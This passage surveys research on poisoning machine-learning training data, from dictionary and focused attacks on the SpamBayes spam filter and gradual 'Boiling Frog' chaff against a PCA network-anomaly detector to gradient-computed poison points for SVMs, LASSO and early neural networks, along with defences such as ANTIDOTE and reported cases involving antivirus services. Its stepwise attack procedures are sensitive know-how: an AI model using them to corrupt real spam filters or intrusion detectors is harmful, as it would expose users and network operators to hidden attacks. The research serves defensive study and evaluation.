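The emails came from the TREC 2005 collection, which the organisers of the Text Retrieval Conference had built to compare spam filters. It contains 39,399 legitimate messages, based on the released mail of the energy company Enron, and 52,790 spam messages. For the main experiments, the researchers drew inboxes of 10,000 emails, half of them spam. They divided each inbox into ten parts, trained the filter on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. They then added attack emails to the training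 data and compared the results.

Nelson gives fuller results in his 2010 thesis. The table shows the effect of adding 101 attack emails, which made up 1% of the training data.

| Words in each attack email | Legitimate mail that SpamBayes marked as spam or unsure |
|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% |
| The 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups | 37% |
| The 25,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups | 19% |
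| An English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words | 18% |

The smaller Usenet list worked as well as a dictionary four times its size because it included slang and common misspellings. Nelson judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at any of these error rates. Nobody asked users, but the judgement is reasonable even for the weakest attack, which misplaced nearly one legitimate email in five.

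How bad the errors are depends partly on where a mail program puts "unsure" messages. In another test, with inboxes of about 1,000 emails and 1% contamination, the dictionary attack sent 12% of legitimate mail to spam and 23% to unsure, compared with 0% and 2.5% without an attack. The filter also caught 98% of spam instead of 80%, because the attack raised the scores of words in spam too. Someone who checked only how much spam the filter caught would have thought it had improved.

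#### One per cent of the messages, most of the words

The 1% figure counts messages, and the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, the 90,000-word version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the clean emails together, and the spelling-dictionary version contained 7 times as many. A single attack email was therefore more than 300 times as long as the average clean one.

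An obvious defence is to refuse to train on very long messages. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate emails in the collection exceeded 5,000 words or other tokens, such as pieces of web addresses. Nelson argues that this wouldn't be a complete defence, because real mail may be longer than the emails in the collection, which had many attachments removed, and because an attacker can split the dictionary among several emails.

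But an attacker who splits the spelling dictionary across emails of at most 5,000 words needs 20 emails to cover it once and 2,000 to cover it 100 times. With 2,000 emails, the rare word in the example would reach a raw score of 0.78, almost as high as before, but the attack emails would make up about 17% of the training data instead of 1%. A dictionary attack must use either conspicuously long messages or a conspicuously large number of them. The 25,000-word list is a better compromise, since at 2% of the messages, the attack emails held only 1.8 times as many words as the clean mail.

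### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one particular email needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues imagine a company competing for a contract. It sends the customer spam containing the names of a rival, its products and its staff. After training on this spam, the customer's filter may hide the rival's bid. The attack emails can be of ordinary length and don't have to affect other mail, so this targeted attack is harder to notice than a dictionary attack.

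The attack's success depends on how much of the target email the attacker can guess before it arrives. Nelson tested 35 legitimate target emails using inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack emails making up 1% of the training data.

| Share of the target's words that the attacker knew | Marked legitimate | Marked unsure | Marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
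| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who knows 30% of the words can usually shift the email from legitimate to unsure, but rarely to spam. If the mail program leaves unsure messages in the inbox, the customer will still see the bid. To get most targets marked as spam, the attacker in this test had to know well over half the words. That much knowledge is plausible for a form letter or a bid on a standard template, but much less so for a personal letter.

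The results in the 2008 paper are weaker. Only 32% of target emails changed class when 100 attack emails were added to an inbox of 5,000 and the attacker had a one-half chance of guessing each word of the target. For the later tests in his thesis, Nelson used only target emails with more than 100 words and fixed the share of words the attacker knew, instead of leaving each word to chance. He considered these tests more accurate. The difference in results suggests that short emails may be harder to target, although neither experiment tested this separately.

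Nelson also dropped the assumption that users label every attack email as spam. He copied the text of legitimate emails and attached headers typical of the attacker's own spam, reasoning that some users would not object to messages that looked harmless. If a user accepts them as legitimate, SpamBayes learns to treat the headers as signs of legitimate mail. When these emails made up 1% of the training data, the share of the attacker's later spam that the filter did not mark as spam rose from about 10% to more than 80%. The filter hardly changed how it treated other people's mail. Nelson found the assumption that some users would accept the attack emails less convincing than the one behind the other two attacks.

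### Adjusting the thresholds

A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam. If all the scores rose by the same amount, spam would still rank above legitimate mail, and only the fixed thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 would be wrong. Nelson and colleagues therefore tried a defence that resets the thresholds at each retraining. It trains a filter on half the data, scores the other half, and chooses the thresholds that best separate messages labelled spam from those labelled legitimate.

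With the defence, SpamBayes marked no legitimate mail as spam and only a moderate amount as unsure, at every level of attack that Nelson and colleagues tried. But it also marked nearly all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox. A user would have had to sort the spam by hand, so the attacker would still have achieved much of what he wanted. The defence's thresholds did not separate spam from legitimate mail adequately, and Nelson and colleagues were still trying others.

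Another defence, RONI, tests each email's effect before training on it. It caught the dictionary emails but missed most of the focused ones. SpamBayes is at least easy to repair once somebody has identified the attack emails, because its parameters are counts and a developer can subtract those emails' counts.

### How the traffic detector models normal traffic

The second study examined attacks that stay hidden until the attacker uses them. The attacks targeted the backbone detector that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had proposed in 2004. The attacker wanted to send a denial-of-service flood, a mass of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim, across a network without setting off an alarm. He prepared with a targeted causative integrity attack, sending extra traffic while the detector was learning what was normal.

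Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, used recorded traffic from Abilene, a network with 15 links between 12 hubs, where customers' traffic entered and left. The records covered 54 traffic volumes: one for each direction of every link, and one each for the entrance and exit at every hub. They gave each volume as a five-minute average, so a week contained 2,016 measurements, each a list of 54 numbers.

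A flood travels from one hub to another along a fixed route. There are 144 such routes, or flows, counting traffic that enters and leaves at the same hub. The network's operator could measure the total traffic on each link but not directly how much belonged to each flow, so the detector had to detect an unusual flow from its effect on the totals.

It did this with principal component analysis, or PCA, a method for finding the main patterns in a large table of numbers. If many links become busy and quiet together, for example, one number can describe most of that change. PCA treats each measurement **x**<sub>t</sub> as a point in 54 dimensions and subtracts the average **c**. It then finds the direction along which the points are most spread out:

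$$\mathbf{v}_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert=1} \sum_{t} \big((\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{c})\cdot\mathbf{w}\big)^2$$

This is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Four components were enough to capture most of the variation on Abilene, and the detector treated movement along these four as normal. The rest of a measurement, called the residual, is

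$$\mathbf{r}_t = (\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{c}) - \sum_{k=1}^{4} \big((\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{c})\cdot\mathbf{v}_k\big)\,\mathbf{v}_k$$

The detector raised an alarm when the squared length of the residual exceeded a threshold. A flood on one flow usually changes the link volumes in a combination that doesn't fit the normal patterns, so it leaves a large residual.

### How added traffic rotates the model

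PCA finds directions with a large spread, so an attacker can make a direction look normal by increasing the spread along it. If the flood's direction makes an angle φ with the detector's normal patterns, a flood of size δ leaves a residual of δ sin φ. The whole flood is visible at 90 degrees but only half of it at 30 degrees, so a flood can be twice as large before it sets off the alarm, if the threshold and everything else stay the same. The attacker therefore uses the training week to turn the detector's normal patterns towards the flow he intends to use.

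Sending the same amount of extra traffic all week wouldn't work, because it would change the average but not the spread. The extra traffic, which Rubinstein and colleagues call chaff, has to vary. If *X* is the existing traffic and *Y* is the chaff, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X + Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

An attacker who adds chaff at random times gains only the second term, while one who can see the existing traffic and adds chaff when that traffic is already heavy also gains the third.

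The researchers compared attackers with different amounts of information. The uninformed attacker decided at random, in each five-minute period, whether to send a fixed amount of chaff. The locally informed attacker could see the traffic entering the network at his own hub. When its volume *x*<sub>s</sub>(*t*) was above a chosen level α, usually the average, he added

$$a(t) = \big(x_s(t) - \alpha\big)^{\theta}$$

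and otherwise nothing, with θ controlling the strength of the attack. He could get this information by breaking into a router or by intercepting the reports that networks collect about their own traffic.

On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. When the locally informed attacker added an average of 4% to the traffic on the links he used, the detector missed about 8%. When he added 10%, it missed 24%. The same amount of random chaff raised the miss rate less. Using more principal components did not protect the detector.

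Despite the sixfold increase, the detector would still have caught about three floods in four after a week of 10% chaff. An attacker who can try only once would probably fail, so the chaff is more useful to someone who can launch several floods and accept that some will be caught.

Nelson's thesis also considers a globally informed attacker who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody could have such powers, but the purpose was to find the limits of this kind of attack. In the simplified version of the problem that Nelson could solve, the best plan put chaff only on the flow that would later carry the flood, even though the network's busiest flows largely determine the principal components. The extra knowledge helped the attacker decide when to send chaff and how much.

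### The Boiling Frog attack

Adding 10% to a link's traffic in one week might attract attention, so Rubinstein and colleagues also tried increasing the chaff over several weeks. They called this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that fails to notice the water around it slowly heating up. Before each weekly retraining, they removed any measurements that had raised an alarm. The attack proceeded as follows:

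1. **Week 1.** The detector trains on clean traffic.
2. **Week 2.** The attacker adds a small total amount of chaff, *A*, to the chosen flow. The clean model checks the week's traffic and discards what it finds abnormal. Most of the chaff is too slight to set off an alarm, so it remains in the data for the next retraining, and the model turns slightly towards the flow.
3. **Week 3.** The attacker increases the chaff to κ*A*, where κ is a little above 1. The slightly poisoned model now does the checking, and it accepts chaff that the clean model might have rejected.
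4. **Week 4 and after.** The chaff grows to κ<sup>2</sup>*A*, then κ<sup>3</sup>*A*, and each retraining turns the model further.
5. **The week of the flood.** The attacker stops sending chaff and launches the flood.

An attacker who increased traffic by 5% each week had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks of poisoning. Nelson's thesis compares weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The 5% and 15% rates significantly increased the share of missed attacks within a few weeks, while the 1% and 2% rates took many weeks to do the same but were less conspicuous.

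Discarding suspicious data before each retraining gave limited protection because the model used to flag the data was drifting too. A separate check against a much older model would have avoided this problem but raised more false alarms as legitimate traffic changed.

The attacker had to plan weeks ahead, which Nelson thought realistic for an event with a known date, such as an election or the Super Bowl. He described the weekly increases as almost unnoticeable, but the experiments counted how many measurements the detector rejected and did not test whether a network engineer would notice the increases on a traffic chart.

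### ANTIDOTE and its cost

The researchers' defence, which they presented in Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, replaced the measure of spread. PCA uses the variance, which squares each value's distance from the mean, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}_i\,\big|\,r_i - \mathrm{median}(r)\,\big|$$

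The values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 1. Adding one value of 1,000 raises the standard deviation to about 408 but the MAD only to 1.5. As with the median, an attacker needs to control half the data to move the MAD as far as he likes.

Unlike PCA, this approach has no quick exact solution. ANTIDOTE uses an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID, which tries many candidate directions and repeatedly narrows its search around the best one. ANTIDOTE also measures distances from a type of median instead of the mean. In one illustration with 35% poisoning by the globally informed attacker, the first component of ordinary PCA swung towards the target flow, while that of the robust version turned only slightly.

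ANTIDOTE also needed a new alarm threshold. The original formula assumed that residuals followed a normal distribution, but the Abilene data contained more large residuals than a normal distribution would produce. Combined with PCA-GRID, the old formula would have raised too many false alarms. ANTIDOTE instead set the threshold using a Laplace distribution, which gives extreme values a higher probability.

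Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE missed slightly more floods and raised slightly more false alarms than the original detector, a difference Nelson considered insignificant. Under moderate poisoning, the original came close to guessing at random, while ANTIDOTE's performance declined much less. ANTIDOTE protected nearly all the flows. One exception was traffic entering and leaving at the Washington hub, which remained moderately exposed with either detector. Even without poisoning, the original detector was weak against floods between Chicago and Los Angeles, which consistently left small residuals because the busy traffic on that route already helped to define what was normal.

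Using ANTIDOTE therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on this network, but somebody has to know that the ordinary method is vulnerable and replace it with a less familiar one. ANTIDOTE also addresses only poisoning that increases the spread of the data, so it would not have protected SpamBayes.

Later work suggests that gradual poisoning doesn't succeed against every detector that retrains on its own traffic. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), Kravchik and Shabtai found that neural-network detectors in industrial systems were harder to poison gradually. They studied a different type of model and data, so their result doesn't cast doubt on the Abilene figures, but it is evidence against treating those figures as typical of anomaly detectors in general.

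### Recorded data and live services

With recorded data, researchers can train one copy of a filter on clean mail and another on poisoned mail, test both on the same messages, and attribute any difference to the attack. This comparison is nearly impossible on a live service. These experiments show that SpamBayes and the PCA detector respond to poisoned training data as described.

The Berkeley researchers placed their emails directly in the training set, so they did not test whether an attacker could get them there. On a working mail system, other defences might reject a 98,000-word message before it reached the learning component. SpamAssassin, another popular filter, combined an algorithm similar to SpamBayes's with hand-written rules, including one against messages with too many different words.

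An attacker would also have to send more emails to poison a larger training set. One per cent of a personal collection of 10,000 emails is about 100 messages, which anyone could send. For a service that trained on 100 million emails, it would be a million.

Recorded traffic also doesn't include users' reactions to the attack. A real user might find legitimate letters in the spam folder and move them back, and each correction would partly reverse the attack. In the worked example, the user would have to move back about 80 letters containing the rare word to lower its raw score to 0.5. Most people would probably turn off the filter first. But a user who checked the spam folder for missing letters might also notice the attacker's hundred copies of the dictionary.

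The traffic experiments simplify the attack in a similar way. The researchers added chaff to a table of recorded traffic volumes and left the rest unchanged. On a real network, extra packets can fill a link and slow other people's traffic, which would alter the measurements and might lead to complaints. An attacker would also have to learn which detector the operator used and when it retrained, and could not test the attack on the operator's records.

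## Computed attacks on standard learning algorithms, 2012 to 2015

The Berkeley researchers designed their attacks by hand, after studying how SpamBayes and the traffic detector worked. Attacking a different program would have required a new idea. From 2012, researchers wrote the attacker's aim as a mathematical problem and had a computer search for the most harmful training data. With small changes, the same procedure worked on a family of standard learning algorithms. All the attacks in these papers were laboratory experiments, often with only 100 to 300 training examples.

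### A problem inside a problem

An attacker who wants to add the most harmful example cannot judge a candidate just by looking at it, because the damage depends on what the learner does with it. He has to work out which model the learner would produce from the poisoned data, and then how badly that model would perform. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give a general form of the problem. For a single poisoned example it is

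$$\max_{x_c}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\},\, w\big)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training. The learner picks the parameters *ŵ* that minimise its training loss on the clean data *D*<sub>tr</sub> plus the attacker's example *x*<sub>c</sub>, which has the label *y*<sub>c</sub>. The left-hand part is the attacker's problem. He fixes the label at the start, then chooses *x*<sub>c</sub> to maximise the loss *L* of the resulting model on a validation set *D*<sub>val</sub> of clean examples, which he uses to measure the damage.

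Trying every possible example is impractical when each has hundreds of features. Instead, the attacker can start from one example, make the small change that raises the validation loss fastest, and repeat. The gradient gives the direction of that change. To calculate it, the attacker needs to know how a slight change to the example affects the trained parameters.

At the end of training, the slope of the training loss is zero, since otherwise the learner could still improve. Moving the poisoned example disturbs this balance, and the parameters must shift to restore it. For a model with one parameter, the size of the shift is

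$$\frac{d\hat{w}}{dx_c} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}/\partial w\,\partial x_c}{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}/\partial w^2}$$

A simple test of this formula is the mean of *n* + 1 numbers, which is the value of *w* that minimises half the sum of (*w* − *x*<sub>i</sub>)². The numerator is −1 and the denominator is *n* + 1, so moving one number by a small amount moves the mean by 1/(*n* + 1) of that amount. The first attack point had the same effect on the centre of Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector. With many parameters, solving a system of linear equations replaces the division.

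### The attack on support vector machines

Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov applied this approach to support vector machines (SVMs) in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. This target mattered because SVMs were among the most popular classifiers for detecting malware, network intrusions and spam, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014).

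An SVM separates two classes with a boundary and tries to leave a wide gap, the margin, on either side of it. In its simplest form, it is a linear classifier, and the sign of *f*(**x**) = **w** · **x** + *b* decides the class. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, training means solving

$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\,b}\; \frac{1}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i f(\mathbf{x}_i)\big)$$

The first term favours a wide margin. The second, the hinge loss, penalises examples that lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and *C* sets how heavy the penalty is. The solution is **w** = Σ α<sub>j</sub>*y*<sub>j</sub>**x**<sub>j</sub>, so each training example contributes to the boundary in proportion to its weight α<sub>j</sub>. The weights divide the examples into three groups.

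| Group | Where the example lies | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | Beyond the margin, on the correct side | 0 |
| Margin support vectors | Exactly on the edge of the margin | Between 0 and *C* |
| Error support vectors | Inside the margin or on the wrong side | *C* |

Suppose that the attacker's example has a weight above 0 and moves a tiny distance, and that no example changes group. Reserve points and error support vectors keep their weights. The margin support vectors must stay exactly on the edge, so their weights and the offset *b* have to adjust. Writing *Q*<sub>ij</sub> for *y*<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>j</sub>**x**<sub>i</sub> · **x**<sub>j</sub> and *S* for the set of margin support vectors, the adjustments satisfy

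$$\sum_{j \in S} Q_{ij}\, d\alpha_j + y_i\, db = -\alpha_c\, dQ_{ic} \;\;\text{for each } i \in S, \qquad \sum_{j \in S} y_j\, d\alpha_j = 0$$

If there are 20 margin support vectors, this gives 21 linear equations for 21 unknowns. A small movement of the attacker's example therefore produces a small, predictable movement of the boundary, and from that the attacker can calculate the gradient of the validation loss. The attack then runs as follows:

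1. Copy an example from the class under attack and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM on the clean data plus this example.
3. Calculate the gradient of the validation loss.
4. Move the example a small, fixed distance in that direction.
5. Update the SVM and repeat until the loss almost stops rising.

The steps have to be small because the equations stop holding once an example changes group. To save time, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov updated the SVM with an existing method that can add or remove one example without retraining from scratch. The search finds a local maximum, where no small change to the example would increase the damage, but a more damaging example may exist elsewhere. With a straight boundary, the damage can keep growing as the example moves away from the rest of the data, so they limited how far it could go.

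The method also works for SVMs with curved boundaries. These replace the product **x**<sub>i</sub> · **x**<sub>j</sub> with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, which amounts to drawing a straight boundary in a different mathematical space. The 2012 attack changes the input features, whereas earlier attacks on such models calculated a harmful point in that different space, where an attacker has no practical way to place one.

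### One image among a hundred

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the SVM received 784 features. They trained it to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each training set held 100 images. The attacker had 500 more for validation, and they measured the final error on about 2,000 test images per digit.

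In the runs shown in the paper, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search began with a randomly chosen, mislabelled image, which did much less damage before the computer altered it. The alterations were visible. For example, the computer straightened the lower part of a 7 labelled "1", making it look more like a 1.

The size of the training set matters here because one image was about 1% of the data, and the SVM had to set 784 weights from 100 examples, which leaves many possible boundaries. *C* also caps the weight of each example, which limits what one image can contribute directly to **w**. In a much larger training set, clean examples would normally outweigh the poisoned one, but the paper includes no test on a larger set.

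The runs shown were also only examples. When the researchers repeated the attack on randomly chosen training sets and added more images, the error rose steadily on average but varied widely between runs, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. The experiment establishes only that a single added image can do severe damage, not how often this happens.

Kearns and Li showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the data can force an error rate of about 1% on any learner. This SVM's error rose by at least ten percentage points, so most of the damage came from how this algorithm handled a small sample, and a better method might have avoided it.

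### Poisoning the choice of features

Developers often select a subset of features before or during training, because a model with fewer features is faster and easier to understand. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked this step in a detector of malicious PDF files. Criminals used PDFs to carry malware because the format can contain scripts and other programs. The detector counted how often each of 114 keywords from the PDF format occurred in a file.

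The attack targeted LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, which all fit a weighted sum of the features to the labels and penalise large weights. LASSO penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so discards the corresponding features. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights and tends to spread the weight over more features. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

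Xiao and colleagues collected 5,993 malicious files and 5,951 harmless ones. They used the first 1,000 to choose the keywords and drew five training sets of 300 files and five test sets of 5,000 from the rest. They capped each keyword's count at 20, because an attacker could otherwise have gained unlimited influence over training by repeating a keyword. With 75 poisoned examples, or 20% of the enlarged training set, LASSO's error rate rose from 2% to 20%. The other two algorithms did slightly better. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did far less damage.

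The selection of features broke down much earlier. To measure this, the researchers compared the features that an algorithm ranked highest before and after poisoning, using an index that corrects for chance:

$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

Here *d* is the number of features available, *k* is the number selected and *r* is the number both selections share. With 114 features and 30 selected, two random selections share about 7.9 on average, which gives an index of 0, while identical selections give 1. For LASSO, the index fell almost to 0 when poisoned examples made up less than 5% of the training data, or about 15 files in a set of this size.

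In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, an index near 0 shows that the attacker can disrupt feature selection. It does not show that he can choose which features are selected, because the attack maximised the detector's error and did not try to make it select particular features. Their conclusion that an attacker could almost arbitrarily control feature selection therefore goes further than the experiment supports. Disruption alone would still matter to an analyst who used the selected keywords to learn what malicious files have in common.

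### The smallest change that produces a chosen model

An attacker may want the learner to produce a particular model rather than the largest possible error. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the two-level problem to cover this case. Their attacker minimises the sum of his risk, which measures how far the learner's model is from the one he wants, and his effort, which measures how much he changes the training data. The name "machine teaching" comes from research on designing the best lesson for a student, a problem with the same mathematical form.

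They tried it on three learners, with deliberately fictitious goals:

- **An SVM trained on 1,600 wines.** The attacker wanted alcohol content to appear to be the only one of 11 measurements related to quality. The computed attack reached this goal with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method.
- **A spam filter trained on 4,601 emails.** The filter used logistic regression, another method based on weighted sums. The attacker wanted it to ignore the word "credit", a useful sign of spam. The computed attack lowered the word's frequency in spam and raised it in legitimate mail, with an effort of 232. Deleting the word from every email would have taken an effort of 390.
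- **A straight line fitted to 101 years of ice records.** Lake Mendota in Wisconsin froze for fewer days over the twentieth century, with a trend of about −0.1 days a year. The attacker wanted to hide this warming trend.

In the lake example, the attack depends on the definition of effort. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, he alters nearly every year slightly. For a trend of −0.1, the changes range from removing 5 days from the first year to adding 5 to the last. If he minimises the sum of the absolute changes, he alters only the last year, adding about 172 days of ice. The second attack changes fewer days in total, 172 against 255, but anyone who looked at the chart would notice it.

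Mei and Zhu suggested that defenders could use the same calculation to find the records an attacker would most likely alter, such as the extreme years in the lake example, and have people check those first. They also warned that many "robust" learning methods of the time would not help, because they assumed clean training data and protected only against changes made to inputs after training.

The wine and spam attacks needed no false labels, but the attacker had to be able to rewrite the features of any training example, including those that other people had supplied. This ability is even less common than the ability to falsify labels. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) consider control over a large part of the training data unrealistic in many applications.

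### Knowledge, labels and real files

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov acknowledged that their attack assumed the attacker knew the training data, which was generally unrealistic. They argued that an attacker could instead use a surrogate, a substitute set of examples from the same source, and that assuming full knowledge gave a worst-case estimate of the danger. Mei and Zhu assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the learning algorithm, which they called "a strong assumption" and a starting point for further work.

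Xiao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use substitute data instead of the real training data. They computed poisoned examples from a separate set of 300 files and added them to the real training sets. The results were much the same as for an attacker who had the real data, so keeping the training set secret would have given this detector little protection. But the substitute files came from the same collection as the real ones. An actual attacker would have to gather files independently and might get a different mixture. The test also assumed that the attacker knew the keywords and the algorithm.

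The reply also fails for some learning problems. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that, in some feature-selection problems, LASSO resists an attacker who cannot see the training data but is highly vulnerable to one who can. In these problems, a few poisoned examples can make LASSO select one particular "unstable" feature, which only an attacker who sees the training data can identify. The proof does not show how common such problems are in practice.

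The attacker's need to control labels is a more serious difficulty. In the digit experiment, the attacker added a 7 labelled "1". Biggio, Nelson and Laskov acknowledged that he could not do this if people he didn't control assigned the labels. He would then need examples that both damage the model and deceive the labeller, a problem they left to later work. The altered images did come to look more like their false labels, but nobody tested whether a person would accept those labels.

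Some services gave outsiders more control. Xiao and colleagues point to PDFRate, an online service that checked PDF files for malware. It let users confirm or correct its verdicts and could use their responses to update its model. Elsewhere, antivirus software labelled files that honeypots had collected. An attacker would then have to make files that the software labelled as he wanted, but he could test them in advance on his own copy. Other attacks need control only over labels. In work from 2011 and 2012 that Cinà and colleagues describe, the attacker mislabels existing examples. Spammers who voted "not spam" on web mail services had similar control over labels.

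Finally, the attacker must turn the computed features into something he can send. This is easy for a digit, because the features are the pixels. For an email, the features are adjusted word counts, and Biggio, Nelson and Laskov described working backwards from them to a real message as an open problem. For a PDF, the calculation might produce a count of 2.6 for a keyword. Xiao and colleagues proposed using the gradient as a guide, trying whole-number changes to the most promising features and keeping the best. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF, but removing them may break the file. Their results concern keyword counts, and they did not send poisoned PDFs to a working detector.

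### The first neural networks

The attacks of 2012 to 2015 all relied on convex losses, which let the learner find the lowest point accurately. Neural network losses aren't convex, and developers usually stop training before the slope reaches zero. The calculation also becomes too large for these networks, because the direct method stores about *p*² numbers and takes time proportional to *p*³ for a model with *p* parameters. A network with 450,000 parameters would require storing about 200 billion numbers in memory.

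Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided both problems in 2017. Their method trains the network for a limited number of steps, then runs the training backwards. At each backward step, it recovers the previous parameters and adds up the poisoned example's effects on them. It therefore doesn't need to train the model to completion or store the parameters from every step.

They first tried small networks with ten hidden units, trained on 100 examples. On a spam task, with 15% of the training data poisoned, the network's error rate rose to as much as 25%, compared with 30% for two linear classifiers. On a task of detecting ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment), the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. Poison made for one linear classifier worked almost as well on the other but did less harm to the network. An attacker would therefore not always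 need to know the exact algorithm.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images of all ten digits and tried to make it misclassify 8s as 3s. With less than 4% of the data poisoned, its error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while error rates on the other digits rose little. Because the attack targeted one class, it would have shown up much less clearly in the overall error rate.

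The larger network, a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, gave a different result. Convolutional networks were then the standard type for image recognition. The researchers trained it on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 and added ten poisoned images, which barely changed the error rate. Ten poisoned images computed for a linear classifier raised that classifier's error rate from 2% to 4.3%.

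This is weak evidence that large networks resist poisoning. The test used ten poisoned images in one simple task, and the search may have failed to find more harmful ones. Muñoz-González and colleagues said that a thorough evaluation had yet to be done. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues still considered it unclear whether attacks meant to raise a deep network's overall error could do much damage in practical settings. None of this applies to backdoors or to attacks that target particular inputs.

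### What a developer in 2015 had reason to fear

By 2015, this research included plain warnings for developers. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) explained that ordinary testing could not measure security, because it assumes that the distribution of the data will not change. They advised developers to describe a likely attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and to simulate the attack before putting a classifier into service. Xiao and colleagues repeated a recent research workshop's prediction that poisoning could become the most important threat to data-driven systems.

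Developers were most at risk if they trained on small collections, accepted files from strangers and let strangers influence the labels. A service like PDFRate met these conditions if its training set was small. About 15 well-chosen files could have disrupted feature selection in a set of 300. In a set of one million, the same 5% share would be more than 50,000 files. A large company that labelled its own data was less at risk, although the experiments didn't establish how the damage changes with the size of the training set.

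Most of the published attacks were also easy to notice. A developer with a clean test set would see an error rate rise from 2% to 20%, even without knowing why. The attack on the word "credit" was a better warning of subtle poisoning, because it aimed to leave the rest of the filter much as it was. For neural networks there was no comparable method to test in 2015, so developers had seen no demonstrated attack but also had no evidence that their networks were safe. Anyone who used an SVM could try the attack on their own system, because Biggio and colleagues had published their code and data in 2014, though attackers could download them too.

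## Reports of poisoning from services in operation

Laboratory experiments can show that poisoning works, but not whether anyone has used it against a working service. There are few public reports of such attacks. In the best-known cases from before 2016, it is not clear that an attacker corrupted a statistical model through its training data. The best documented is a series of attacks on antivirus companies, whose automated systems only partly resembled machine learning. The attacks on Gmail are a clearer example, but they date from 2017 and 2018. The most famous case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, may not have involved poisoning.

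A report of poisoning is useful only if it shows who is reporting the attack and whether they saw it themselves. It must also show whether the system learned its behaviour from data, whether the attacker acted through that data or only through inputs to a finished system, and how someone noticed the attack.

| Case | Who reported it | Learned model? | Through training data? | How it came to light |
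|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky antivirus, 2012 | The company | Partly | In a broad sense | Harmless programs set off alarms |
| Microsoft antivirus, 2013 | The company | Partly | In a broad sense | Customers complained |
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft, the press and outside observers | Disputed | Disputed | Tay's tweets were public |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | A Google researcher | Yes | Yes | Google saw bulk false reports |
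| Ransomware files on VirusTotal, 2020 | McAfee | Not shown | Possibly | Analysts saw an odd rise in reports |

### Antivirus companies copying each other's verdicts

Antivirus companies received far more suspicious files than their staff could examine, so they automated most of the work and shared the results. VirusTotal, a service central to this, ran each uploaded file through many companies' products and passed the file and the products' verdicts on to the industry.

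A German computer magazine tested the weakness of this arrangement in 2009. It created a harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 products flagged the file. Securelist's *On the way to better testing* describes how Kaspersky repeated the test on a larger scale for a press event in January 2010. Its staff made 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 repeatedly over several days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files.

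ESET (2010), a competitor, objected that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky accepted that some products had probably reacted to suspicious features in the files instead of copying its verdict. The ten files without false detections could have shown how often this happened, but Kaspersky's account gives no result for them. The two companies nevertheless agreed that false alarms could spread from one company to another, as a researcher from each wrote in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*.

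The companies had a commercial reason to copy. Magazines paid for tests that ran products on hundreds of thousands of files, and the testers could not check every file by hand. If most products flagged a harmless file, a product that correctly treated it as safe could lose marks.

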